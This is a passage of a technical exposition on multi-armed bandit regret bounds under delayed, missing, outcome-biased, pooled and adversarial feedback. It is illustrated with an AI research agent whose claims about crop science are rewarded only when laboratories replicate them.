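Choose any $q$ and take all the claims that the agent has made in one direction so far. After $d(q)$ further claims, about a fraction $q$ of them should have verdicts. If there are $m$ such claims, the chance that fewer than half the expected number arrive is at most $e^{-qm/8}$. So to collect $n$ verdicts, the agent needs no more than about $2n/q$ claims and then a wait of $d(q)$. Putting this into the elimination proof divides the cost of gathering evidence by $q$ and replaces $d$ with $d(q)$:

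$$R(T) = O\left(\min_{0<q\le 1}\left\{\frac{R_0(T)}{q} + d(q)\right\}\right)$$

where $R_0(T)$ now stands for the sum of $\log T/\Delta_a$ over the poorer directions. The $O$ again means that constants are left out. The bound holds for every $q$, so the lowest value counts.

Suppose half the crop agent's verdicts take six months and the other half take ten years. The average delay is 63 months, or 1,260 claims, which is longer than the agent will work. But with $q$ at one half, the bound is twice the undelayed regret plus 120. The agent doesn't need to know $q$ or tell a late verdict from one that will never come, because it counts only the verdicts it has received.

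The cancer project finished 50 of its 193 planned experiments, so the bound is finite only for $q$ up to about 0.26. At that value, an agent would need about 3.9 times as many claims (193/50) to learn the same amount. In the social-science project SCORE, teams completed replications for 83% of the papers they started, so the factor would be about 1.2.

The factor of 3.9 assumes that the agent waits for the slowest of the 50. If it relied only on the faster half, $q$ would be 0.13 and the factor 7.7, but the wait would be shorter, perhaps close to the typical 181 weeks. This could be the better choice for an agent with a horizon of 60 months.

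All of this assumes that a verdict's chance of arriving doesn't depend on what it would have been. If laboratories drop soil-bacteria replications at random, half of the rest will still succeed. If they drop failing replications more often than successful ones, the remaining verdicts make the direction look better than it is, and collecting more of them won't correct the error. The cancer project may have had this problem, so 3.9 is best read as the optimistic case.

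Completion rates can also differ between directions. Suppose laboratories replicate only a tenth of the claims about light schedules, the best direction, and all the claims in the other nine. Ordinary elimination keeps making claims in all ten directions until it has enough verdicts on light schedules, and nine-tenths of those claims are in poorer directions.

Lancewicki and colleagues propose a phased version that sets a target number of verdicts for each phase. When a direction reaches the target, the agent stops making claims in it until the others reach it too. In this case the extra claims would all go to light schedules, where they add no regret. In the researchers' simulation of this situation, with ten directions and 20,000 rounds, the phased version's regret stopped growing for long stretches, while ordinary elimination kept losing reward.

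### When laboratories fall behind

Delays can also change over time, for instance when the laboratories have a backlog. Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback*, covered this case with an algorithm whose only assumption about the delays is that they don't depend on the agent's choices. The delay term in their bound is the largest number of outstanding verdicts times the average gap. For the crop agent that is 120 × 0.18, or about 22 again. The full theorem has an additional factor of $\log K$, here about 2.3. Apart from logarithms, the bound matches the best that any algorithm could achieve.

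If an agent makes 320 claims a month and laboratories replicate only 100, as in the earlier example, the backlog reaches 13,200 claims after 60 months. With the same average gap of 0.18, the delay term would be about 2,400 replications and still rising. This figure overstates the damage, because a backlog that builds up after the agent has settled on the best direction does it no harm. The lasting problem is that the agent gets verdicts on only 31% of its claims, so it needs about 3.2 times as many claims to collect the same evidence.

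The laboratories could use their capacity better by replicating a random 100 of each month's 320 claims instead of working through the backlog in order. They would return as many verdicts, but on directions the agent is still considering rather than ones it dropped a year earlier. The other 220 claims would never get a verdict, but this does no harm beyond the factor of 3.2 because the draw doesn't depend on the outcome.

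### An agent 100 times faster

The table repeats the example for an agent that makes 2,000 claims a month, with the same six-month wait and ten directions. The last row assumes the observed replication rates match the true ones.

| | 20 claims a month | 2,000 claims a month |
|---|---|---|
| Claims in 60 months ($T$) | 1,200 | 120,000 |
| Delay ($d$) | 120 | 12,000 |
| $K \times d$ | 1,200 | 120,000 |
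| Replications if every claim is on light schedules | 840 | 84,000 |
| Replications lost by choosing blindly for $d$ claims | 22 | 2,160 |
| Claims that elimination needs to drop the nine poorer directions, without delay | about 14,200 | about 23,400 |

Both agents lose 2.6% of their possible replications to the blind period, and $Kd$ equals the whole horizon for both. But the delay matters more to the fast agent because it has enough claims to learn from.

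The slow agent would need about 14,200 claims before the confidence intervals of successive elimination separated. It makes only 1,200, so it would never drop a direction, even without a delay. The intervals are very wide because they have to hold for every direction throughout the agent's work. An ordinary significance test could usually distinguish a replication rate of 0.7 from one of 0.5 with about 90 verdicts per direction. But making 90 claims in each of ten directions would take 45 months, and the last verdicts would arrive in month 51, leaving nine months to use what the agent had learned. The slow agent's main problem is the number of directions, and it would gain more from starting with five than from getting its verdicts immediately.

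The fast agent needs about 23,400 claims to get enough evidence, which takes a little less than 12 months. Without a delay, it would lose about 4,200 replications. Because the deciding verdicts arrive six months later, it makes another 12,000 claims across all ten directions, and the loss rises to about 6,400.

If the agent were another 100 times faster, at 200,000 claims a month, it would lose 216,000 replications to the delay but only about 5,900 to gathering evidence. The second loss is small because it grows with the logarithm of the horizon. The only ways to reduce the loss from the delay are to get verdicts sooner or to start with better information about the directions.

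An older guarantee does not apply for the same reason. *Multi-Armed Bandit Problems with Delayed Feedback* (Guha, Munagala and Pál, 2010) studies agents that begin with a probability distribution over each direction's rate. It gives an efficient method that earns at least a constant fraction of the best achievable reward, provided that the delay $d$ becomes negligible compared with $T/\log T$ as the horizon $T$ grows. Making the agent faster raises $d$ and $T$ together, so the delay stays at a tenth of the horizon and the condition is never met.

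They had a good reason to aim for a fraction of the reward instead of a regret bound. When the number of directions is close to the number of rounds and rewards are rare, a regret bound can be larger than the total reward available. The same could easily be true for a research agent with thousands of possible topics and few claims that replicate.

### Directions that share features

A verdict on one direction can also be informative about others if replication rates depend on features that directions share, such as the crop, the type of stress, or whether the trial took place in pots or in a field. In a linear bandit, each direction has a list of $n$ numerical features, and its replication rate is a weighted sum of them. The weights are unknown but the same for every direction, so a verdict on soil bacteria in pots also helps estimate the replication rate of seed coatings in pots.

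Schlisselberg, Zhang and Mansour (2026), in *Near-Optimal Stochastic Linear Bandits with Delay*, extended successive elimination to this case:

1. Choose a target precision, which starts out coarse.
2. Work out which mix of the active directions would estimate the weights most accurately.
3. Draw claims from that mix until enough verdicts have arrived on every direction in it.
4. Estimate the weights, drop the directions that now look clearly worse than another, halve the target precision, and return to step 2.

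Step 3 is where the delay causes trouble. The most accurate mix may include a direction only rarely, and the agent could wait a long time for enough verdicts on it. Schlisselberg and colleagues showed that the agent can raise the share of every direction in the mix to a reasonable minimum while losing only a constant factor in accuracy. Their bound is

$$R(T) = O\left(\min_{0<q\le 1}\left\{\sqrt{\frac{nT\log(KT)}{q}} + \max_a d_a(q)\right\}\right)$$

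where $d_a(q)$ is the delay quantile for direction $a$. The median delay is never more than twice the average, so setting $q$ to one half gives a simpler form: $\sqrt{nT\log(KT)}$ plus the average delay of the slowest direction. The delay term does not depend on the number of directions or the number of features.

The bound covers the least favourable gaps, so it doesn't contain $\Delta$, and missing verdicts matter less in it. With the cancer project's completion share, the first term grows by a factor of $\sqrt{3.9}$, or about two. When the gaps are small, an agent needs many verdicts to tell directions apart, but it loses little by confusing them.

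Suppose the slow agent had 1,000 possible directions with five features each. In 60 months it would make only about one claim per direction. If it treated the directions as unrelated, the usual worst-case bound, $\sqrt{KT}$, would be about 1,100, close to the total number of claims it makes. With shared features, the first term of the bound would be about 290 and the delay would add 120, again without constants.

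In an earlier paper, *Delayed Feedback in Generalised Linear Bandits Revisited*, Howson, Pike-Burke and Filippi (2023) were the first to prove a bound for this kind of problem whose delay term doesn't grow with the horizon. But that term is $n^{3/2}$ times the average delay. With five features and an average delay of 120, it is about 1,340, more than the number of claims the agent makes, so the bound would have been useless here.

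Howson and colleagues' setting is closer to real research in two ways, though. The 2026 theorem assumes a fixed list of directions and rates that are exact weighted sums of the features. Howson and colleagues let the list change every round, as it would for an agent that keeps thinking of new studies. Their model also includes logistic regression, a standard way to predict yes-or-no outcomes such as verdicts.

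Both results depend on choosing the right features. If seed-coating studies replicate poorly for a reason the features leave out, such as small samples, the agent will misjudge them no matter how many verdicts it collects on other directions.

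## Theorems for verdicts that are late in a biased way or cannot be traced

The theorems for stable replication rates assume that successful and failed replications take equally long. When the delay depends on the outcome, the verdicts that have arrived are a biased sample of all the verdicts.

Crop research could easily produce such delays. A lab testing whether a treatment keeps plants alive through drought learns of a failure when the plants die, but it can't confirm a success until the season ends. If the claim is that a treatment makes plants flower early, the first flowers confirm it, and the lab learns of a failure only after a whole season without them.

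### A better direction that looks worse for 32 months

Let direction A be the drought-survival claims, 60% of which replicate. Laboratories confirm their successes after 12 months and report their failures after two. Direction B is the early-flowering claims, 40% of which replicate. Laboratories confirm these successes after two months and report the failures after 12. The agent makes 20 claims a month in each direction for 60 months, or 2,400 in all.

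At the end of month 6, the claims from the first four months are old enough for a quick verdict. On average the agent has seen 32 failures and no successes from A, and 32 successes and no failures from B. If it keeps splitting its claims evenly, the share of successes among the verdicts received changes as follows.

| End of month | A (true rate 60%) | B (true rate 40%) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0% | 100% |
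| 12 | 0% | 100% |
| 24 | 45% | 55% |
| 32 | 50% | 50% |
| 60 | 55% | 45% |

An agent that uses successive elimination would drop A for good at the end of month 10, without waiting for month 32. By the end of month 10 it would have 64 verdicts in each direction, and the margin around each observed rate would be 0.49, so A's upper bound of 0.49 would be below B's lower bound of 0.51. A's first success could not arrive until two months later. Over the 60 months the agent would lose about 440 of the 1,440 replications it could have had. An agent that ignored the verdicts and split its claims evenly would lose 240.

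### Counting each missing verdict both ways

Lancewicki and colleagues changed successive elimination so that missing verdicts can't mislead it. Their method counts every missing verdict as a success when it computes a direction's upper bound, and as a failure when it computes the lower bound. For a direction with $m$ claims, of which $S$ have succeeded and $F$ have failed so far, the bounds are

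$$\text{upper} = 1 - \frac{F}{m} + \sqrt{\frac{2\log T}{m}}, \qquad \text{lower} = \frac{S}{m} - \sqrt{\frac{2\log T}{m}}$$

In month 10, A has 200 claims and 64 failures, so its upper bound is 0.96. B has 64 successes, so its lower bound is 0.04. The agent keeps both directions.

In this example, though, the agent would also keep both directions for all 60 months. Because it continues to make claims, some always lack verdicts, and A's lower bound would not pass B's upper bound until month 72, even without the square-root margins. The agent would lose the same 240 replications as one that ignored the verdicts.

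With more time the method does find the best direction. Lancewicki and colleagues proved that

$$R(T) \le \sum_{a:\,\Delta_a>0}\frac{1166\log T}{\Delta_a} + 4\log K\left(\max_{a:\,\Delta_a>0} d_a\!\left(1-\tfrac{\Delta_a}{4}\right) + d_*\!\left(1-\tfrac{\Delta_{\min}}{4}\right)\right)$$

where $d_*$ is the delay quantile of the best direction and $\Delta_{\min}$ is the smallest gap. If every direction has the same delays, the second term is of the order of $\log(K) \cdot d(1-\Delta_{\min}/4)$. The quarter comes from the way missing verdicts widen the intervals. If a share $\Delta/4$ of the older verdicts is missing in each of two directions, the missing verdicts blur the comparison by up to half the gap. The other half has to cover the sampling error and the newest claims.

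For a gap of 0.2, the agent must therefore wait until 95% of verdicts have arrived. The gap determines this quantile, whereas the bound for delays that don't depend on outcomes holds for any quantile. At SCORE's completion rate of 83%, $d(0.95)$ is infinite and the theorem guarantees nothing. The cancer project's 26% would be too low for any gap, because even a gap of 1 requires 75%.

### How much of the wait is unavoidable

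Lancewicki and colleagues also proved that no method can avoid such a wait altogether. Take 100 claims in each of two directions whose replication rates are 0.6 and 0.4. In both directions, 60 verdicts come back at once, 30 of them successes. The 40 late verdicts are 30 successes and 10 failures in the better direction, and 10 successes and 30 failures in the poorer one. Until the late verdicts arrive, the two records look the same, so any rule can only guess. A guess loses half the gap on average, or 0.1 replications per claim. In general, for two directions, the loss can be at least

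$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\cdot d(1-2\Delta)$$

This nearly matches the upper bound, but the lower bound uses the wait until 60% of verdicts arrive, while the upper bound uses the wait until 95% arrive. The lower bound also has a factor of $\Delta$ that the upper bound lacks, though Lancewicki and colleagues think it belongs in both.

Their simulation had three directions and 60,000 rounds. Verdicts on successes in the best direction and failures in the other two arrived after 5,000 rounds, and all other verdicts were immediate. Ordinary successive elimination dropped the best direction. The confidence-bound rule UCB favoured the poorer directions at first and never made up the loss. The version with widened bounds had lower regret. Every verdict arrived eventually, so the simulation doesn't show what happens when replications stall.

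The bias does much less harm if the agent knows how timing and outcome are related. An agent that knew A's failures always arrive within two months could count any older claim without a verdict as a success. *Delay as Payoff in MAB* (Schlisselberg, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) studies an extreme case in which the delay is itself the reward. If an agent earned one point for every month that treated plants survive, a plot still green after eight months would already have earned at least eight points. In this case the delay adds to the regret at most the second-longest average delay among the directions. The general bound is much worse here because $d(1-\Delta_{\min}/4)$ can easily equal the longest possible delay, as the same paper points out.

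### When silence may mean failure

An agent that learns only from replication-gated rewards can't tell a failed replication from an unfinished one. The shared record in Google DeepMind's escrow proposal would help only if the agent learned from the record as well as from its rewards.

Manegueu, Vernade and colleagues (2020) showed in *Stochastic bandits with arm-dependent delays* that more data doesn't always help. If the agent observes only successes, it sees the same data whether every claim in a direction fails immediately or every claim would replicate but the verdicts never arrive. No method can tell these cases apart, which makes this an identifiability problem.

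The same ambiguity distorts comparisons when only some verdicts have arrived. If light schedules have a true success rate of 70% but only half their verdicts are in, they show successes on 35% of their claims. They then look worse than seed coatings, which have a success rate of 40% and every verdict in.

Manegueu and colleagues get around this by assuming a limit on how slowly verdicts arrive. After $m$ further claims, the share of verdicts still outstanding is at most $m^{-\alpha}$, where a smaller $\alpha$ allows longer waits. With $\alpha$ = 0.5, at most 10% are outstanding after 100 claims, and with $\alpha$ = 0.3 at most 25%. Their algorithm, PatientBandits, treats silence as failure when it estimates a direction's rate, then adds an allowance for the successes that may still come:

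$$U = \hat\mu + \sqrt{\frac{2\log(2KT^3)}{n}} + \frac{2}{n^{\min(\alpha,\,1/2)}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of claims made in the direction. With $\alpha$ = 0.3, the last term is still 0.5 after 100 claims and 0.13 after 10,000.

For each poorer direction, the regret bound is the larger of $64\log(2T)/\Delta$ and a delay term that doesn't grow with the number of claims $T$. For a gap $\Delta$ of 0.2 and 10,000 claims, the first is about 3,200. The delay term is 40 when $\alpha$ is 0.5, but rises to about 5,500 at 0.3 and 2.6 million at 0.2. Very long waits can therefore make the guarantee useless for any realistic agent.

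The agent also has to know $\alpha$, or at least a safe lower limit, in advance. Manegueu and colleagues proved that an algorithm tuned to perform optimally with very slow verdicts can't also adapt to quicker ones, so a cautious setting may keep regret higher than necessary. Too little caution is also dangerous. In a simulation with success rates of 0.6 and 0.8, where the better direction had the longer delays, PatientBandits found the better direction, but a rival method designed for equal delays settled on the wrong one, and its regret grew in proportion to the horizon.

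The assumption requires the share of results still outstanding to shrink towards zero, so replications that never finish break it for every $\alpha$. To remove the ambiguity, replications would also have to report failures. Lancewicki and colleagues reran one of the PatientBandits experiments with successive elimination, which counts reported failures, and it had lower regret than PatientBandits at every gap they tried.

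### Learning without verdicts on the best direction

The widened bounds need verdicts on the best direction as well as on the poorer ones, because an agent drops a poor direction only when the best one's lower bound has risen above it. Han (2026), in *Regret without Optimal-Arm Feedback under Reward-Dependent Delays*, a preprint, proved that an agent can manage without them. The method, called Balanced Historical Optimism, has no lower bounds:

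1. For each direction, count every missing verdict as a success and add a margin for sampling error.
2. Keep the lowest value that this score has ever had.
3. Find the direction with the highest score, and every direction whose score is within a margin of it.
4. Make the next claim in whichever of these has had the fewest claims.

With high probability, the best direction's score stays at or above its true rate, however many of its verdicts are missing. The scores of the poorer directions fall as their failures arrive. The method never drops a direction permanently, so it can return to one that has fallen behind when the leading score drops.

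The method counts missing verdicts as successes, so unreported successes in the poorer directions do no harm either. The guarantee holds even if laboratories never report a success in those directions, as long as they report every failure there within some fixed time. Replication payments show successes but not failures, so an agent that saw only payments would score every direction as perfect under this method.

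Han's bound applies for any $c$ from 0 up to, but not including, 1:

$$R(T) = O\left(\sum_{a:\,\Delta_a>0}\frac{\log(eKT)}{(1-c)^2\,\Delta_a} + \frac{D_c\log^2(eD_c)}{1-c}\right)$$

where $D_c$, here at least 1, is the longest delay quantile $d_a(1-c\Delta_a)$ among the poorer directions. The agent doesn't need to choose $c$, so the lowest value of the bound counts. For a gap of 0.2, $c$ = 1/4 requires 95% of verdicts, as before, but only in the poorer directions. With $c$ = 0.9 the requirement falls to 82%, which SCORE's completion rate of 83% would just meet, though the first term becomes 100 times as large as with $c$ = 0.

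At $c$ = 1, no method works. Suppose 20% of the claims in each of two directions never get a verdict, and half of the rest replicate. If all the lost claims in one direction would have replicated and all those in the other would have failed, the true replication rates are 0.6 and 0.4, but the observed rate stays at 0.5 in both, however many claims the agent tests. The lost verdicts therefore hide a gap of 0.2. The cancer project's losses could hide a gap of up to 0.74.

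The theorem assumes that replication rates and the list of directions are fixed, that each verdict is labeled with its direction, and that failures are reported explicitly. It doesn't need a record of which claim a verdict belongs to. Its constants are so large that, with two directions, a gap of 0.2 and no delay, the bound exceeds the total number of claims until the agent has made nearly 1.5 million. In the example with A and B, the method would still be splitting its claims evenly after 60 months.

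Han's simulations covered 59 combinations of delays and missing verdicts. When verdicts arrived only for the best direction's failures, ordinary successive elimination dropped that direction in all 768 runs. Balanced Historical Optimism had lower regret than the widened-bounds method in 56 of the 59 cases and tied in the other three. In 11 of those 56 cases, however, its regret was at least 90% of what an even split would give. A simpler rule, which keeps the same scores but always picks the highest, did better in 40 cases.

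Another experiment asked the agent to choose between four programs that recognise handwritten digits. Every error was reported, but the best program's correct answers were reported either 5% of the time or never. At 5%, its accuracy among reported answers would settle at 66%, below that of the two worst programs. After about 65,000 rounds, Han's method had 19% of the regret of an even split between the programs. Averaging the reports had 31% to 32%, or 133% to 168% when the second-best program's correct answers were also hidden. When the reports were unbiased, averaging did better, with 6% to 15% after about 16,000 rounds, against about 40% for Han's method. Han's method is worth using only if selective reporting is severe and the agent works for a long time.

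### Shared features make biased delays more expensive

In their 2026 paper on shared features, Schlisselberg and colleagues also proved that the loss from delay can grow with the number of features when the length of the delay depends on the outcome.

For separate directions, the average delay limits the loss. By Markov's inequality, at most a share $\Delta/4$ of verdicts take longer than $4/\Delta$ times the average delay. Each poor claim made in that time adds the gap $\Delta$ to the loss, so $\Delta$ cancels and the loss is about four times the average delay.

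With shared features, a missing verdict on one direction also distorts the estimates for others. Schlisselberg and colleagues handle this in rounds, each with a target precision $\varepsilon$:

1. Decide in advance which claims will count towards the estimate, and make them.
2. Keep making claims in any active direction until a share $1-\varepsilon/\sqrt{n}$ of the chosen claims in each direction have verdicts, where $n$ is the number of features.
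3. For each direction, compute a high and a low estimate by filling in each missing verdict with the value that pushes the estimate furthest up or down.
4. Drop the directions that are clearly worse than another, and halve $\varepsilon$.

The claims have to be fixed first because a sample made up of whichever verdicts arrived early would be biased. The agent also needs separate estimates for each direction, since a success in a pot study might raise the estimate for one direction and lower it for another. With five features and a precision of 1/8, the agent waits for 94% of verdicts, and with 100 features it waits for 99%. The regret is

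$$R(T) = O\left(\sqrt{nT\log(KT)} + n^{3/2}\log^2 T\,\log\log n + \sqrt{n}\,\log T\,\max_a \mathbb{E}[d_a]\right)$$

where $\mathbb{E}[d_a]$ is the average delay in direction $a$. For the slow agent with five features, 1,200 claims and an average delay of 120, the delay term rises from 120 to about 1,900 before constants, so the guarantee is empty.

Schlisselberg and colleagues proved that the factor $\sqrt{n}$ is unavoidable, up to logarithmic factors, using an example with many directions and one clear winner. The early verdicts are the same for all the other directions, so an agent learns nothing about which direction wins until it tries the winner or the late verdicts arrive. The proof requires $n$, the number of features, to be at least $32\log(\bar{d}n)$, where $\bar{d}$ is the average delay. At an average delay of 120, that means about 340 features, so an agent with five might be able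 to avoid this factor.

### Verdicts that arrive in a lump

An agent may receive only a total, such as "14 of your claims replicated this month". Pike-Burke, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Bandits with Delayed, Aggregated Anonymous Feedback*, studied this case, in which the agent knows neither the claims nor the directions that the successes came from. Their algorithm works in phases:

1. Make a long, unbroken run of claims in each active direction, and credit every success that arrives during the run to that direction.
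2. Drop any direction whose average is below the best one's by more than a set tolerance, then halve the tolerance.
3. Make another run of claims in one of the remaining directions and ignore the successes that arrive. This "bridge period" keeps the old phase from affecting the next.

Some successes still get credited to the wrong direction. At the start of a run, successes from the previous direction are still arriving, and at the end some of the run's own successes have not yet arrived. If delays have the same distribution in every direction, the number of claims whose results arrive from the previous direction is about the same as the number whose results are missing at the end. The error in the total is then about the average delay times the difference between the two directions' success rates.

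With a six-month wait and success rates of 0.7 and 0.5, each run must last longer than a year to show any difference between the two directions. If the agent works on light schedules for 12 months after a run on soil bacteria, the successes recorded in the first six months come from soil bacteria, and the average for light schedules is 0.6. If the agent then switches back for another 12 months, the average for soil bacteria is also 0.6. Trying ten directions once would therefore take more than ten years. A faster agent would need just as long, because it would also make more claims during the six-month wait.

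If the agent knows the average delay $\mathbb{E}[d]$, the worst-case regret is

$$R(T) = O\left(\sqrt{KT\log K} + K\,\mathbb{E}[d]\,\log T\right)$$

The factor $\log T$ disappears if the delays also have a known maximum that is not too large. The bound then matches, up to logarithms, the one that the queue method of Joulani and colleagues achieves when each verdict is labelled with its direction. Pike-Burke and colleagues concluded that pooling makes the problem almost no harder. In their simulations, with rates of 0.5 and 0.6 and 250,000 rounds, regret was higher than the queue method's but settled at a constant multiple of it. When the delays varied widely, the version of the algorithm that uses their variance dropped the poorer direction only shortly before the end.

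Labels help more than that comparison suggests, because successive elimination, which requires them, has since removed the factor $K$ from the delay term. Pike-Burke and colleagues did not settle the best possible bound for pooled verdicts, so part of the difference between the bounds with and without labels may come from their algorithm. Their theorem also assumes that delays don't depend on outcomes and that the average delay is finite, which rules out replications that never finish.

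Recording which claim each verdict belongs to helps even more when delays depend on outcomes. The agent can then compare the directions using only claims that are old enough for every verdict to have arrived. Schlisselberg and colleagues use this idea for one of their confidence bounds in the delay-as-payoff paper. For directions A and B, the agent would ignore any claim less than 12 months old. An ordinary significance test usually needs about 100 verdicts per direction to tell 0.6 from 0.4, and the agent makes that many claims in five months. It could therefore choose the right direction in month 17, whereas the averages of all the verdicts received would not favour A until after month 32. The method only works if every replication finishes by a known deadline, because the agent can't tell how an abandoned one would have ended.

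## Theorems for a research field that shifts during the wait

If replication rates change while the agent waits, delay does more harm, because a late verdict reflects the field as it was when the agent made the claim. Since then, a research direction may have run out of easy findings, or a new instrument may have made a poor direction reliable. These theorems don't cover changes caused by the agent's own learning.

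Theorists call this the adversarial setting, because the theorems must hold even if an opponent picks the replication rates to hurt the agent. In most versions, including those below, the opponent fixes all the rates in advance and can't react to the agent. Crop science has no such opponent, but a guarantee that holds against one also holds for every milder pattern of change. Regret now compares the agent with the single direction that would have produced the most replications over the whole period.

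### A field that changes every six months

The agent from the stable case has ten directions, 20 claims a month for 60 months, and a six-month wait. Suppose that at the start of every half-year, a fair coin toss for each direction decides whether all or none of its claims from the next six months will replicate. The verdicts on those claims arrive in the following half-year, after the coins have been tossed again, so they give no information about which directions work by then. Any rule therefore gets an average of 600 replications out of 1,200 claims.

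The luckiest of the ten directions wins about 7.4 of its ten tosses on average, so an agent that always chose it would get about 886 replications. The regret is therefore about 286, whatever the agent does. With immediate verdicts, the agent would find a direction that works after about one failed claim per half-year, and it would get about 1,190 replications.

The general lower bound comes from the same idea. Group the claims into batches of length $d$. The agent gets no verdict on a batch until the batch is over, so it is in effect placing $T/d$ bets, each worth up to $d$ replications. In a game of $n$ bets with $K$ options, regret is of the order of $\sqrt{n\log K}$ times the size of a bet, which here comes to

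$$d\sqrt{\frac{T}{d}\log K} = \sqrt{dT\log K}$$

### From many learners to one

Weinberger and Ordentlich (2002) studied constant delays in an easier problem, where the learner finds out how every option would have done, including those it didn't choose. *Delay and Cooperation in Nonstochastic Bandits* (Cesa-Bianchi, Gentile and colleagues, 2016) describes how to apply Weinberger and Ordentlich's method to bandits. With a delay of $d$ rounds, $d+1$ copies of an algorithm designed for immediate feedback take turns choosing. By a copy's next turn, the feedback on its previous choice has arrived, so the delay doesn't affect any copy. Each copy makes $T/(d+1)$ choices and has regret of the order of $\sqrt{KT/(d+1)}$, so the total regret is of the order of $\sqrt{(d+1)KT}$.

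For the crop agent, that is about 1,205, more than the number of claims it makes. Each of the 121 copies would get about ten claims, enough to try every direction once, and no copy would learn from another's verdicts.

Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues used a single learner instead. They adapted a standard method called Exp3, which keeps a probability for each direction and adjusts it by an exponential factor:

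1. Give every direction the same probability. Draw the direction of each claim at random, and record the probability $p$ that it had.
2. When a verdict arrives, compute an estimated loss $\hat\ell$. For the direction of that claim, it is $1/p$ if the replication failed and 0 if it succeeded. For every other direction, it is 0.
3. Multiply each direction's probability by $e^{-\eta\hat\ell}$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, and rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

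Suppose $\eta$ is 0.004 and the agent chooses each direction with probability 10%. If a soil-bacteria claim fails to replicate, its estimated loss is 10 and the direction's probability falls to 9.6%. If the direction's probability had been only 2%, the estimated loss would have been 50. Dividing by $p$ compensates for the agent getting few verdicts on directions it rarely chooses, so the estimates are right on average.

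The regret has three parts, leaving out constants. Moving from an even split to the best direction in small steps costs $\log K/\eta$. The estimates are noisy, because a direction with a low probability occasionally gets a very large estimated loss, and this costs $\eta KT$. The delay costs $\eta dT$, because the agent always acts on probabilities that are missing the last $d$ updates, each of which would have shifted them by about $\eta$. Together,

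$$R(T) \lesssim \frac{\log K}{\eta} + \eta(K+d)T$$

and the best choice of $\eta$ gives a regret of the order of $\sqrt{(K+d)T\log K}$. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues proved that, apart from logarithms, no algorithm can do better than

$$\sqrt{T(K+d)}$$

The formula now adds the number of directions and the delay under the square root instead of multiplying them. For the crop agent, it gives about 395 with the six-month wait and about 110 without it. Unlike in a stable field, the extra loss from delay keeps growing with the number of claims.

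### Late verdicts of different lengths

Replications don't all take the same time, so later work replaced $dT$ with $D$, the total delay over all claims. According to *Adapting to Delays and Data in Adversarial Multi-Armed Bandits* (2020), Quanrud and Khashabi proved the first bound of this kind in 2015, for learners that see how every option did. Two groups extended it to bandits in 2019, but their algorithms had to know $T$ and $D$ in advance to reach the best rate.

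Zimmert and Seldin (2019), in *An Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Bandits with Arbitrary Delays*, removed that requirement. Their algorithm counts the outstanding verdicts each time it makes a choice, and it learns in smaller steps as the running total of these counts grows. They proved that

$$R(T) \le 4\sqrt{KT} + \sqrt{8D\log K}$$

which matches the lower bound up to a constant factor. The constants matter here, though. For the crop agent, the right-hand side is about 2,070, so the bound guarantees nothing over 1,200 claims. Making more claims per month doesn't fix this, because the delay term grows in proportion to the number of claims. With ten directions, the guarantee means something only if the agent works for more than about 18 times as long as it waits for a verdict. That is about nine years for a six-month wait, and 69 years for the average wait in the cancer project.

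A few very late verdicts do less harm than the total delay suggests. If the first 110 claims got their verdicts only at the end of the 60 months and all the others got theirs immediately, $\sqrt{D}$ would be about 355. Zimmert and Seldin's refined version skips verdicts that have been outstanding for too long, and each skipped claim adds at most one lost replication to the bound. Here that would be about 110, again leaving out constants.

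The agent can also skip replications that never finish, but doing so loosens the bound considerably. In SCORE, 17% of papers had no completed replication. If the same share of the agent's claims never got a verdict, skipping them would add 204 to the bound. In a stable field, the same losses only raise the number of claims needed by a factor of 1.2. The adversarial bound must allow for the possibility that the missing verdicts were the ones that mattered.

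Hiring more laboratories does not solve the problem either. *Adversarial Bandits with Multi-User Delayed Feedback* (Li, Guo et al., 2023) studies a learner that gets feedback from several users on every choice, which resembles having $M$ laboratories replicate every claim. The regret bound and the number of verdicts are both proportional to $M$, so the bound per verdict doesn't fall. In the coin-toss example, extra laboratories would only confirm that a direction worked last half-year, which the agent would learn anyway.

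Delay still slows learning when the agent chooses from a continuous range, such as the thickness of a seed coating, instead of from ten directions. In *Lipschitz Bandits with Arbitrary Feedback Delays*, Liu, Chen and Huang (2026) studied choices whose replication rates vary smoothly along the range. They proved that when rewards change and delays are arbitrary, delay adds a term of the order of $\sqrt{D}$, ignoring logarithms and the dimension of the range. Their algorithm divides the range into ever smaller regions. If a result arrives for a region it has already divided, it uses the result to update the smaller regions inside.

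### Why a faster agent doesn't lose less per claim

In a shifting field, the share of replications that the agent loses has a floor that depends only on how long verdicts take and how long the agent works. The regret per claim is

$$\frac{\sqrt{T(K+d)}}{T} = \sqrt{\frac{K}{T} + \frac{d}{T}} = \sqrt{\frac{K}{mH} + \frac{L}{H}}$$

where $m$ is the number of claims per month, $L$ the lag and $H$ the horizon in months. As the agent speeds up, the first term shrinks to nothing and the second stays the same. What remains is $\sqrt{L/H}$, which for a six-month lag and a 60-month horizon is about 0.32.

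| Claims per month | Regret per claim, immediate verdicts | Regret per claim, six-month wait |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.091 | 0.329 |
| 2,000 | 0.009 | 0.316 |
| 200,000 | 0.001 | 0.316 |

These figures are calculated from worst-case rates with the constants omitted, so they show how the loss scales but not how large it would be. The coin-toss example omits no constants and confirms the scaling. An agent that made 2,000 claims a month would still face ten tosses in 60 months and still lose about 0.24 replications per claim.

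Recent theory supports the conversion from months to claims. Ryabchenko, Attias and Roy (2026) study a related problem in *A Reduction from Delayed to Immediate Feedback for Online Convex Optimization*. They place decisions and feedback on one continuous timeline and also measure a delay by the number of decisions made before the feedback arrives.

To halve the floor, the agent must get its verdicts in a quarter of the time or work for four times as long. For a floor of 0.1, the horizon would have to be 100 times the lag, or 50 years for a six-month lag. In a stable field, the same agent loses only 0.018 replications per claim to the blind period over 60 months, and that loss falls faster as the horizon grows, in proportion to $L/H$ rather than $\sqrt{L/H}$.

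### Algorithms for both kinds of field

Someone who runs a research agent won't know in advance whether replication rates will stay the same. If the agent uses successive elimination and the field shifts, it may permanently drop a direction that later becomes the best. If it uses an algorithm designed for arbitrary change and the field is stable, it may keep losing replications it could have saved. Best-of-both-worlds algorithms aim for the right rate of loss in either case without being told which one applies.

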